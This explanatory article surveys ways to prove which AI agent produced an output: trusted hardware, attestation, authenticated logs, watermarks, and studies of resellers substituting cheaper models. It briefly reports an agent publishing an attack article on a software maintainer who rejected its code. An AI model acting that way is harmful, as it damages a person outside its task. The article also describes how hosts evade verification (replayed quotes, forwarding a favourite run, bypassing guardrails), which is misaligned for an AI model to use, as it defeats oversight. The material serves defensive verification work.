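# Proving Which AI Agent Produced an Output: Trusted Hardware, Attestation, Authenticated Logs and Behavioural Watermarks

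## What must be proved, and who might cheat

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, calls a tool such as a search engine or a payment service, and reads the result. Agents buy goods, write code and delete files for people who do not watch each step. When something goes wrong, someone may need to establish which agent acted, what software it was running, and whether the surviving record is complete.

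Four kinds of evidence can help answer these questions. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator. Remote attestation is a statement signed by that hardware that identifies the software it loaded. An authenticated log is a record in which a reader can detect later changes. A behavioural watermark is a secret statistical pattern in the agent's choice of actions. Attestations and log signatures help only if someone preserves them, but the watermark is part of the actions themselves, so it can survive if someone removes the other evidence.

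### The reseller dispute

Suppose a small company subscribes to a purchasing agent from a reseller that advertises the agent as its own. The company asks for one replacement laptop at no more than $1,500. The agent orders forty nonrefundable laptops. The reseller hands over a log with no warning about refunds and blames its supplier. The supplier replies that its agent never handled the order. The reseller may have been passing requests to the supplier's agent all along, or it may have switched to a cheaper one.

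The provider is the supplier, which developed the agent and wants its work attributed correctly. The host is whoever controls the machine on which the agent runs. The record-holder stores the record and can edit it before others see it. The verifier is the person who later checks the evidence, such as an insurer or a court's expert. One company can hold several of these roles. The reseller here is the record-holder, and it is also the host if it runs the agent's software on its own servers.

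The record in question is the trajectory, an ordered list of the agent's actions, its tool calls and the observations that came back. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for watermarking agents' behaviour, defines it as a sequence of entries, each tagged as a decision or an observation. This definition excludes the model's private reasoning, which developers increasingly hide or encrypt, and the reasoning summaries shown to users, which may not match the underlying computation.

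Gao and colleagues also spell out what such a reseller can and cannot do. It meters and bills usage, so it has a legitimate reason to store, read and process every trajectory. It can delete entries, either to shorten the log or to remove the ones that name the provider. It can also paraphrase observations and rename tools, but it leaves the order of steps unchanged. It lacks the provider's secret keys, and it cannot rerun past actions, because their effects are real: the forty laptops have already been ordered. It also has to keep the log believable, because the log supports its invoices and an auditor could compare it with the provider's own record of consumption. These limits fit a reseller that only edits the log afterwards better than one that also runs the agent, because a host can interfere with actions as they happen.

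### Hashes, signatures, keyed functions and p-values

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single comma gives a very different one, and finding two files that share a string should be infeasible. A customer who kept only the hash of a log on Monday can hash the log again on Friday to check whether it has changed, but can't tell from the hashes what changed.

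A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this message. The check doesn't show whether the message is true, and it works only while the signature is attached. A reseller that relays a rebranded log drops the provider's signature, as Gao and colleagues point out, so the recipient can't verify where the log came from.

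A keyed pseudorandom function takes a secret key and an input and returns a number that looks random to anyone without the key. The same key and input always give the same number, so two parties who share a key can each compute it independently. Gao and colleagues use HMAC-SHA512, a standard keyed hash, to produce numbers between 0 and 1 that steer which action the agent picks. A detector with the key later recomputes the numbers and checks whether the recorded choices follow them.

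Some agreement will occur by chance, so auditors use a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compute it by shuffling in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a study of sellers who swap one model for another. Say an auditor has 100 answers from a genuine model and 100 from a suspect service, and computes a score for how much the two groups differ. She mixes all 200 answers, splits them at random into two new groups of 100, computes the score again, and repeats this 1,000 times. If 12 of the random splits differ at least as much as the original groups did, the p-value is 0.012. This does not mean that the service has a 1.2% chance of being honest, which would also depend on how common dishonest services are. But an auditor can use the p-value to fix an error rate in advance. A detector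 that reports a watermark whenever p is 0.01 or below will have a false positive rate of about 1%, meaning that it wrongly reports a watermark in about one unmarked trajectory in a hundred.

### Six claims that are easy to confuse

The parties to the laptop dispute could each prove something true and still not settle it, because the dispute involves at least six different claims: that this code ran, that this model answered, that this action took place, that nothing was left out, that the action was authorised, and that this provider's agent produced it.

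The claim that certain code ran concerns the program around the model, meaning its instructions, its tool list and the loop that connects them. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of identity standards for agents, distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that a person has delegated to it. Each can have its own credential. They write that a credential for the running process "authenticates the container and not the content". It establishes that the process at the other end of the connection is trusted, but not what that process will do next. Even a perfect credential for the whole agent would have this limit, because the same model can give different outputs to the same input.

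Genuine code can still send its requests to the wrong model. In many agents, lightweight control software on one machine sends requests through an application programming interface (API) to a model on someone else's server. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025), a framework for authenticating agents' outputs, assumes that such outside services behave as specified. Under that assumption, it is enough to prove that a reply came from the provider's server. Without it, that proof doesn't show which model ran there.

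A log entry reading "order placed" may record only that the agent requested the order; the payment could have failed, or the shop could have cancelled. A log can also mislead as a whole even if every entry is authentic. Grigor and colleagues say their framework authenticates outputs but does not guarantee that the host has no covert influence over the agent. The host may still delay outputs, suppress them or disclose only some. If the reseller ran the purchasing agent five times and forwarded the run it liked best, that run would pass every check.

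Authorisation is a separate question from authorship. An agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, after he rejected its code. Nobody had claimed responsibility when The Decoder reported the case, but the operator later came forward in a statement that appears in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh or reading the article before it was published, but said they usually answered the agent's reports of new comments with messages like "you respond, dont ask me". Proving which agent wrote the article would not settle whether such messages counted as permission. In long tasks, a series of individually authorised steps can also add up to an outcome that nobody approved, as Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) describe in *Who Governs the Machine?*.

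A reseller who rebrands an agent wants to defeat the last claim, that a particular provider's agent produced the trajectory. Text and image watermarks sit in the words or pixels and point to the system that generated them. When software turns a model's text into structured tool calls, the action log loses most of the wording, so evidence about actions must come from the agent's choice of actions or from signed records of them.

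### Claims against cheats

Which evidence helps depends on who is lying as well as what they are lying about. An outsider has no role in the transaction but may forge a log or pose as the agent. The host and the record-holder have the powers already described. The vendor is the company whose keys sign the attestations. It may be a chip maker or a cloud company, though a cloud company that only operates the machines counts as a host. The provider may cheat by disowning a harmful purchase or by running a cheaper model than it advertises. Each cell in the table below names the evidence that can help against one of these parties.

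| Claim | Outsider | Host | Record-holder | Cloud or chip vendor | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This code ran | hardware, attestation | hardware, attestation | attestation, if it survives | none | hardware, attestation |
| This model answered | hardware, attestation | hardware, attestation | attestation, if it survives | none | hardware, attestation |
| This action took place | log | hardware, attestation, log | log, if its signatures survive | log with an outside copy | log with an outside copy |
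| Nothing was left out | log | log with an outside copy | log with an outside copy | log with an outside copy | log with an outside copy |
| The action was authorised | log of signed permissions | log of signed permissions | log of signed permissions, if it survives | log of signed permissions | log of signed permissions |
| This provider's agent produced it | attestation, log, watermark | attestation; watermark, if the host cannot reach the key | watermark; attestation and log, if they survive | watermark, if the key is kept off the vendor's hardware | attestation; log with an outside copy |

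An "outside copy" is a copy of the log, or at least a recent hash of it, held by someone the cheat does not control. Without one, whoever writes the log can omit an entry when writing it or later delete entries from the end. The table's entries for models also assume that the model itself runs inside the trusted hardware. In the row on authorisation, the log can preserve the customer's signed limit of $1,500, but a person still has to judge whether the purchase fell within it.

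The watermark is most useful against the record-holder, who can delete attestations and signatures but cannot change what the agent did. It is much weaker against the provider, which holds the key, because everyone else must trust the provider's report of a test that only it can run. A missing watermark is also weaker evidence than a present one. If the provider finds no mark in the laptop trajectory, a cheaper substitute may have placed the order, the reseller may have damaged the mark, or the agent may have had too few real choices to embed one.

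### Evidence of model substitution

A customer who pays for a named model usually sees only the answers, and a cheaper model can give answers that look much the same. According to Cai and colleagues, a seller might instead run a smaller model of the same family, a compressed copy that stores its numbers at lower precision, or a model from another developer. The main motive is saving money, though a seller may also reroute requests when its servers are busy. A seller who expects an audit can also mix genuine and substitute answers at random, recognise test questions and send only those to the real model, or withhold the technical data that auditors rely on.

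The tests that needed only text did badly at detecting the subtler swaps. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's writing from that of its compressed copy, but accuracy stayed around 50%, which is chance. Asking a model what it was revealed at best the name of its model family, and a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" usually spoiled even that answer. These experiments showed that a seller could cheat unnoticed, but they didn't measure how many sellers do.

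*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to leading models, often in countries where the developers do not sell it. It found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services, 15 of them run by individuals without transparent identity information. From September to December 2025, the researchers tested three popular services in depth with a fingerprinting method that sends chosen questions and matches the replies to known models. Of 24 endpoints (each being one model sold by one service), 11 failed. Two services sold "GPT-5" that answered like GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of them charged the full official price. Another charged 9% more than the official rate for GPT-4o-mini and gave answers resembling those of Qwen2.5-7B.

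Fingerprinting relies on a statistical match, which can be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on endpoints they had built, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints should fail, so error alone is unlikely to explain 11 failures, although the 3% figure comes from only three honest set-ups. Fingerprinting also cannot show intent, and the three services were not a random sample.

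A correct fingerprint did not guarantee the advertised service either. All three services sold a Gemini-2.5-flash whose fingerprint matched the real model's, yet its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions fell from about 84% to 37%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had turned off the model's thinking or shortened it. If so, the services named the model correctly, but customers still got less than they paid for.

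Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, repeated the exercise in November 2026 with newer models. They bought GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 through 20 relays, services that forward requests to several companies' models, and put 25 questions to each model five times. They then compared the answers with those from the official service. Seven of the ten low-price relays differed noticeably from the official model, against two of the ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would turn up about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), so the evidence for a link is suggestive at most, and Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and lost accuracy. The evidence is stronger for some individual relays. At one low-price relay, the model sold as Claude Opus 5 got 41% of the scored answers right, against 100% for the official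 service, and the gap was almost as large when the team retested it 11 to 18 days later.

Other relays changed between visits. Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model, and seven gained or lost a flag, so an audit in one month is weak evidence about a purchase in another. Some relays also misbehaved in ways unrelated to which model answered. Four returned tool calls in the first round although the request had forbidden them. Sellers bill by the token, a unit of text, and five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service counted for identical requests. One relay where the team could check the account balance had charged for the extra tokens.

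When an agent can take actions, a middleman who alters its instructions is more dangerous than one who substitutes a cheaper model. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) examined 28 paid and 400 free routers, which pass agents' tool-calling requests to models. They found one paid router and eight free ones injecting malicious code. Wu and colleagues confirmed no injection in 3,332 responses, but they sent harmless one-off requests, which may not trigger an attack aimed at working agents.

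Auditing has since become cheap. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a service to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the pattern of picks works as a fingerprint. An audit takes 250 requests, costs between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents and produces a single p-value. The method has two weaknesses that matter in a dispute. A relay that recognises the questions can send them to the genuine model, and a low p-value may reflect a changed setting or a hidden instruction instead of a different model.

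If a reseller sends only some requests to a cheaper model, the substitution is, as *API-TAIL* (2026) puts it, "invisible in any single response". Auditors detect it by collecting many answers, so they learn how the service usually behaves. An audit of this type can't settle who ordered the laptops. For that, the customer needs evidence about the specific trajectory that placed the order, and someone has to create that evidence at the time.

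### People posing as agents

The substitute can also be a person. Grigor and colleagues report that developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and that others allegedly manipulated an agent's outputs to advertise crypto tokens or to approve salary payments. Their sources are three posts on X from 2024, so these cases are more useful as illustrations of what a host can do than as evidence that it happened.

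The case of Nate, a shopping app, is better supported, though by charges and not findings. The company told users that its software would complete their online purchases automatically. According to the US Justice Department, its founder, Albert Saniger, used hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines to complete the orders by hand, told employees to keep the automation rate secret and restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it. Fortune (2025) reported that officials put the true rate at "effectively zero percent". A receipt and a delivered parcel could have proved that a purchase took place, but not whether software or a contractor had placed the order.

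## Running the agent in trusted hardware and attesting its outputs

Nate's customers had no evidence of what was running when an order went out. Running the agent's program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) can provide some evidence. If the program also adds a hash of its output to the hardware's attestation, a customer can later check that this program issued the order. Whether that rules out a contractor depends on what the program does, since it could forward its requests to a call centre.

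### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and confidential GPUs

Cloud companies split each physical server into several virtual machines, which a program called the hypervisor manages. Whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read and change anything in those machines' memory, including an agent's instructions. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. In Intel's versions, the processor encrypts the protected memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds, and it detects attempts to alter the contents. TEEs differ mainly in how much software they enclose, all of which the customer has to trust.

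An enclave in the strict sense, such as one created with Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), contains a single program and leaves the operating system outside. Most programs rely on an operating system, so developers usually add a thin substitute such as Gramine, which intercepts the program's requests to the outside and protects its stored files. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran language models in SGX and found complex software awkward to set up, partly because Gramine's support for some of those requests is incomplete.

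A confidential virtual machine isolates a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP are the main versions. Agent software written for ordinary Linux runs in one unchanged, but the customer must trust the entire operating system and its services. The customer must also set up some protections that Gramine applies automatically, such as disk encryption.

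Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Nitro Enclaves, which are more like small virtual machines than SGX enclaves. Each boots from an image containing its own Linux kernel. AWS's hypervisor isolates the enclave from the customer's other software and attests to its contents, so anyone who relies on the enclave has to trust AWS.

Large models need graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode. In this mode, the GPU works alongside a confidential virtual machine, and the hardware encrypts the data that passes between them. On servers with several GPUs, it also encrypts the traffic between GPUs. A verifier needs two pieces of evidence, one from the CPU about the virtual machine and one from the GPU about itself.

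A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that holds keys and records measurements, which are hashes of the software a machine loads. It does not isolate the agent, which runs in ordinary memory, so the host can interfere with the agent after the chip has recorded a clean start. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of how remote attestation works, points out that a TPM does not inspect the machine itself and needs another component to supply the measurements.

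The chip stores these measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot simply overwrite a register; it can only extend it, by this rule:

PCR_new = Hash(PCR_old ‖ measurement)

The symbol ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. Each new value depends on everything recorded before it and the order in which it was recorded, so a malicious program that loads late cannot erase the record of its own loading. AWS offers TPM-style attestation for whole cloud machines, but according to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, the two registers for the earliest boot code hold constant values so that AWS can update that code safely. A verifier therefore can't use them to tell one version of that code from another.

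### What to measure

AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists separate hashes for a Nitro Enclave's whole image, its kernel, its application, the parent machine's access role and identity, and the certificate that signed the image. If someone starts the enclave in debug mode, the hardware reports only zeros, and a verifier should reject the result. None of these hashes covers data that enters the enclave after it starts.

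That leaves a choice about five parts of the agent. The runtime is the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. A guardrail is software that checks the agent's inputs, tool calls or answers and blocks those that break a rule. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, the tool list defines what the agent can call, and the weights are the numbers that make up the trained model.

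| Part | What its measurement identifies | What stays unproved without it |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | the code that handles every message | whether other code altered or rerouted messages |
| Guardrail | the checks and their settings | whether any check took place |
| System prompt | the standing instructions | whether the developer told the agent, say, to favour one shop |
| Tool list | the tools on offer and the addresses they use | whether "place order" went to the shop or to a substitute |
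| Model weights | the model loaded for use | whether a cheaper or altered model answered |

Developers have reasons to leave parts of an agent out of the measurement. For example, they may regard the system prompt as valuable property. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) measure an open-source guardrail and the program around it, then load the developer's agent as a secret. Users can check the guardrail without seeing the system prompt, but two agents with different prompts produce the same measurement. In the laptop dispute, the supplier's agent and a cheaper substitute could both run inside the same public wrapper, and the attestation would not show which one had run.

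A measured program can close this gap by measuring what it loads. Birkholz and colleagues describe this approach for starting a computer: permanent code on the chip measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can measure an application. Likewise, an agent's runtime could hash the system prompt on arrival and include the hash in the attestation. The prompt would stay private, but in a dispute the provider could reveal it to an expert, who would hash it and compare the result with the attested hash. The runtime must hash the prompt before acting on it and prevent the agent from changing the hash.

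A provider may also want to run a model on a customer's machines while keeping its weights secret. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes a draft format for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. The provider encrypts the weights and signs a list of approved runtime measurements. A key service then sends the runtime a fresh challenge, checks its attestation and releases the decryption key only if the measurement is on the list. The service encrypts that key so that only the attested runtime can read it, which stops a middleman from getting a usable copy by relaying someone else's attestation.

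In the foundation's demonstration, the key was released for an approved measurement but not for a changed one. It used synthetic attestations and a placeholder key, so it tested the release rule but not the hardware. Even on real hardware, releasing the key would show only that the runtime could use the model. A verifier would still have to read the runtime's code to learn whether it used that model for every answer. Attestation also does not stop an approved runtime from exporting the weights if its code includes a function that does so.

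### Attestation step by step

RFC 9334 defines three main roles: the attester produces evidence about its own state, the verifier appraises it, and the relying party acts on the result. In the laptop dispute, the attester would be the server that ran the agent, the verifier might be a technical expert, and the relying party might be an insurer deciding whether to pay. The verifier also needs the vendor's assurance that the hardware's signing key is genuine, and it needs reference values, the measurements expected from acceptable software. The host should not be the only source of these values, because it could list its own altered program as acceptable.

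An attestation that binds an output then goes as follows:

1. The hardware hashes the program as it loads and stores the measurement *m*.
2. The verifier sends a nonce *n*, a fresh and unpredictable value, and the user sends the input *x*.
3. The program produces the output *r*, computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*) and asks the hardware for an attestation.
4. The hardware signs *m*, *d* and *n* together.
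5. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the signing key up to a root certificate that the vendor publishes.
6. The verifier compares *m* with the reference value, recomputes *d* from its own copies of *x* and *r*, and compares *n* with the nonce it sent.
7. The relying party decides what to do with the result.

The value *d* binds the attestation to the output. Suppose *x* is the request for one laptop at no more than $1,500, and *r* is the order for forty. If the reseller later edits the order to read "one", the verifier's hash no longer matches the *d* that the hardware signed. The reseller also cannot replace *d*, because it does not have the signing key. Hashing also keeps the attestation small. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* specifies a maximum of 1,024 bytes for a program's own data, far less than many agent outputs. The program has to mark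 where the input ends and the output begins; otherwise "buy 4" followed by "0 laptops" would give the same hash as "buy 40" followed by " laptops".

Each kind of tampering makes a different check fail:

| What someone changes | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| The measured code | *m* differs from the reference value |
| The input or the output | the recomputed hash differs from *d* |
| The nonce, by replaying an old attestation | *n* differs from the nonce the verifier sent |
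| The attestation itself | the signature is invalid |

If the program leaves out the input and signs only *d* = Hash(*r*), the attestation doesn't prove which input produced the response. An attested "yes, go ahead" would pass every check even if someone displayed it under a different question.

The nonce shows that the hardware signed the attestation after the verifier chose the nonce, but the measurement may be older. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in an attestation may have originated long before the signature, for instance when the machine started. They list two alternatives to nonces: signed timestamps, which need a clock that the attester can trust, and epoch identifiers, which a central service periodically sends to everyone. Epoch identifiers suit an agent that acts overnight while no verifier is online to send a nonce. An authentic Nitro attestation must contain a timestamp,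 but the nonce is optional.

Disputes often start months later, when attestations are harder to verify. AWS says a Nitro enclave's certificate expires three hours after issue, and its instructions tell verifiers to check that the current date falls within every certificate's validity period. An insurer that followed these instructions a month after the laptop order would reject a genuine attestation. It could instead check whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing, but then it would want independent evidence that the attestation existed at that time. Similarly, someone who did not send the nonce cannot tell whether it was fresh unless the sender kept a record.

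### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues tried the method on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run tools and talk to people on chat platforms, by running it in a Nitro enclave. The enclave's startup script restricted network access, launched a small local server and configured OpenClaw to use that server as its only model. Every input, tool call and output went through this server, which applied the guardrail and passed requests to GPT-5.1 over the internet. A separate server inside the enclave requested the attestations.

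They tested two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki is a program that checks the factual claims in an answer by searching the web. Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the enclave proved that the guardrail code sent text there and acted on the reply, but not that the reply could be trusted. The same limit applies to any model behind an outside interface.

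The team then simulated three attacks. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100 trials and the agent's response in another 100. Verification caught every attempt, because the measurement failed to match in the first attack, the signature in the second and the hash in the third. This is good evidence that the software makes its comparisons correctly. The trials did not include attempts to break into the enclave or fool the guardrail.

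Tasks took 25% to 38% longer inside the enclave. A Llama Guard check took 547 milliseconds on average, compared with 421 outside, and a Loki check took 20.4 seconds instead of 16.0. These percentages are rough because response times varied widely between requests. Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5, which a person waiting for a chat reply would hardly notice.

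The enclave needed a machine costing $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small machine that could run OpenClaw without an enclave. Most of the difference arises because a Nitro enclave has to hold its whole system in memory, which requires a larger machine. Over a 30-day month, the bill would rise from about $7.50 to $138. That increase could matter to a hobbyist running a chatbot, but much less to a company whose agent can place large orders.

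A valid proof shows that the guardrail ran, but Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should advertise it as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. The guardrail also has to be open source so that users can check its measurement, which lets a malicious developer study it and practise on a private copy until harmful answers get through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers and still presents a valid proof.

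A developer might also attack from inside the enclave. The agent is not measured when it enters, and if it can run arbitrary commands, it may be able to bypass the guardrail or interfere with the program that requests attestations. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only text prompts from the developer, not executable code. This would reduce the risk, but the measured program would still need to be free of other flaws.

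Their Telegram demonstration had a weaker binding than their main design because the hash covered the response but not the question. A user asked the bot whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token and requested an attestation. The bot advised against it and supplied the attestation. The reply mentioned the token and the sum, so it would have been hard to pass off as an answer to something else, but many replies are less specific.

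### Action evidence packages and an emulated TPM

Proof-of-Guardrail attests a response, but a dispute over a purchase also needs a record of who authorised what. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, starts from such a record, which he calls an action evidence package, a signed, append-only account of an action, the person or policy that authorised it, the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome. The agent's own software writes this record, so if the host replaces the model or turns off a safety filter, the software can keep signing well-formed records that misstate what ran.

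Sokolov's remedy is to tie each record to a signed statement about the machine. A TPM can issue a "quote", a signature over the current values of chosen registers and a short field that the caller fills in. Sokolov filled this field with the hash of the recorded outcome combined with the verifier's nonce. The signature then covers the machine's state, the outcome and the nonce, so it no longer matches if any of them is changed.

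He tested the idea on a single workstation with swtpm, a program that imitates a TPM. A simulated startup filled four registers, one of which held a value standing for the model. A short script played the verifier. It checked the signature, the nonce and the hash of the outcome, and compared the registers with a recorded good state. Sokolov ran four cases:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Good state and a fresh nonce | Attested |
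| A different value in the model's register, as if someone had swapped the model | Contested: the signature was valid but the registers did not match |
| An old quote offered in reply to a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome offered with a genuine quote | Rejected |

The swapped model is the most useful case for a customer, because the record of actions still looked properly signed and authorised, and only the register showed the change. Sokolov reaches an overall verdict by combining these results about the machine with a separate finding on authorisation.

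The experiment shows that the parts work together, but it provides no hardware security, because an emulated TPM is ordinary software and whoever controls the computer can get its keys. The record was synthetic, and the value for the model was an arbitrary label rather than a hash of real weights. Sokolov acknowledges these limits and adds that many real deployments do not measure their models either, so swapping the model would not change the registers. He has also submitted the design to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes RFC 9334. As of August 2026, *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) was still an individual draft, which anyone may submit.

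### The missing nonce check in Project Veraison

In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026), Sokolov next replaced his script with Project Veraison, open-source verification software that follows RFC 9334. This time he extended the outcome's hash into a register, so the field in the quote held only the nonce. Veraison accepted a good quote and rejected both a quote with a different outcome and one with a single altered byte. But it also accepted replayed quotes, with no equivalent of his earlier "expired" result.

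Veraison gives each kind of hardware its own checking module, or scheme. The framework generates a nonce for each session, and each scheme is responsible for comparing it with the nonce in the evidence. The TPM scheme that Sokolov used checked the signature and the registers but never read the nonce in the quote. The framework still copied the session's nonce into the final report, so a reader could easily have assumed that the scheme had compared the two.

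A dishonest host could exploit this by running the genuine agent on Monday, saving a valid quote, and switching to altered software on Tuesday. Monday's quote would still pass verification. The host could not use it to authenticate a different purchase, because the TPM signed the outcome too, but the quote would mislead anyone who took it as evidence that the genuine software was still running.

Sokolov then read the code of four other schemes. A second TPM scheme also failed to compare the nonces, but three schemes for other hardware, including AMD's SEV-SNP, did compare them. He demonstrated the flaw by experiment only in the first TPM scheme. He used an emulated TPM, but that matters less here than in his earlier study because the flaw was in the verifier's software, which would have treated a quote from a real chip the same way.

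The repair adds one line of code that makes the quote's nonce available to Veraison's rules, and a rule that rejects the quote if that nonce differs from the session's. With both changes, Veraison accepted a quote in its own session and rejected an identical copy in a later one. Sokolov reported the problem to the project on 28 June 2026. On 10 July, a contributor proposed a change that exposes the nonce and adds replay tests, and a maintainer approved it. That change does not include Sokolov's comparison rule, so anyone who uses a TPM scheme should test it with an old quote before relying on it.

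The two experiments also put the outcome in different places, which affects what a verifier needs later. One puts the outcome's hash in the quote's own field, so a verifier can check each quote against a single outcome. The other extends a register, whose value depends on every outcome added so far. If the agent takes twenty actions and extends the same register each time, the verifier needs all twenty outcomes in the right order to recompute the final value. This makes gaps easier to notice, but a single lost entry can prevent the verifier from checking anything after it.

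### Why a verifier cannot simply rerun the agent

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and most services pick one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the model gave "order 1" a probability of 90% and "order 40" a probability of 1%. A verifier who reran the same model on the same request would probably see an order for one laptop. That would not show that the record of an order for forty was false, since about one run in a hundred would produce such an order.

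Output binding still works despite this randomness because the verifier does not have to rerun the model. She hashes the recorded input and output and compares the result with the signed value. Sokolov writes in his first paper that the binding ties the output to the attested state, but does not show that the model could have given no other output. The binding also does not stop a host from running the model several times and forwarding only the output it prefers, since each run has a valid attestation.

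Sokolov lists further items that the attestation would have to cover to make the output reproducible, including the sampling settings and the internal state of the random number generator when the model began generating. The seed, the number that starts the generator, can replace that state only if the software resets the generator for each answer and always uses the same algorithm.

Even then, different hardware may give different results, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. GPUs split long sums among many small processors and can combine the parts in different orders. A tiny difference can change which token the model chooses, and every later token depends on that choice. The verifier would therefore need the same numerical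 software and hardware, set up in the same way. To rerun an agent, she would also need the same replies from its tools, but a shop's prices and stock, for example, will have changed by the time anyone investigates.

### What confidential inference costs

In the Proof-of-Guardrail tests, the main model ran elsewhere, so the measured delays do not include any slowdown from protecting it. To attest the model as well, a provider can run it on a confidential GPU. In recent measurements, this reduced throughput, the amount of text a server produces per second, by anywhere from about 1% to nearly 40%.

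Chrapek and colleagues measured throughput losses of 4% to 8% on NVIDIA's H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Measured against the unprotected speed, as is more usual, throughput fell by 15.0% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. They report these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower, confidential speed. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer on average for the first token. The larger model reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with about 40 without it. Wang and colleagues did not identify which steps caused the slowdown, but they advise reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity as a starting point for similar machines.

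Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the performance of confidential computing on the newer B200. The GPU's calculations ran at almost full speed, and nearly all the slowdown came from communication. To produce each token, the main processor sends the GPU many separate commands, and each one took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. With one common serving program, the delays on about 185 commands added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds. Recording the commands in advance and sending them as one batch removed most of this delay. In a synthetic test, batching cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

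Confidential mode also slowed SGLang, a popular program for serving models. SGLang normally copies each finished token back to the main processor while the GPU starts on the next. Confidential mode forced the GPU to wait for the copy, which cut throughput for the model Qwen3-8B by 34% to 39%. With NVIDIA's software patches, a different model on one GPU lost a median of 1.2% of its throughput across ten combinations of input and output length, and 6.5% in the worst case. A model with 229 billion parameters lost 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight, where the remaining loss comes from encrypted traffic between the GPUs.

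| Measurement | Hardware | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | one H100, Intel TDX | 15–17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard SGLang | one B200, Intel TDX | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | one to eight B200s, Intel TDX | about 1–3% |

The lowest figures come from authors at the company Confidential.ai, and they exclude the time needed for attestation and for starting the protected machine. But they compare the same computer with protection on and off, which makes them more informative about the cause than a comparison across studies. *EnclaveX* (2026), which tested NVIDIA's H200, found that the penalty shrinks as inputs grow longer and the server handles more requests together. Chrapek and colleagues had found the same on the H100.

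Agents may lose more performance than the headline figures indicate, because they often read a long page and reply with a short tool call. When Asad and Grunseid limited answers to 256 tokens and varied the input from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, one model lost 9% to 14.5%, with the largest loss on the longest input. Its GPUs split the work within each layer, so they had to exchange data constantly. A second model, set up so that its GPUs exchanged much less data, lost 11% on the shortest inputs and 2% on the longest.

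Ordinary processors can also run smaller models inside a TEE. Chrapek and colleagues measured throughput losses of about 5% to 6% for SGX and 6% to 11% for TDX when running Llama 2 on a single processor. When they split the work across two processors, the TDX overhead rose to between 12% and 24%, partly because the hardware encrypts all data passing between them.

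## Proving calls to models and tools on other people's servers

Many agents run only a small program of their own, which calls models and tools on other companies' servers. Even if the reseller attested that program, the verifier would still need evidence that a particular server sent a particular reply.

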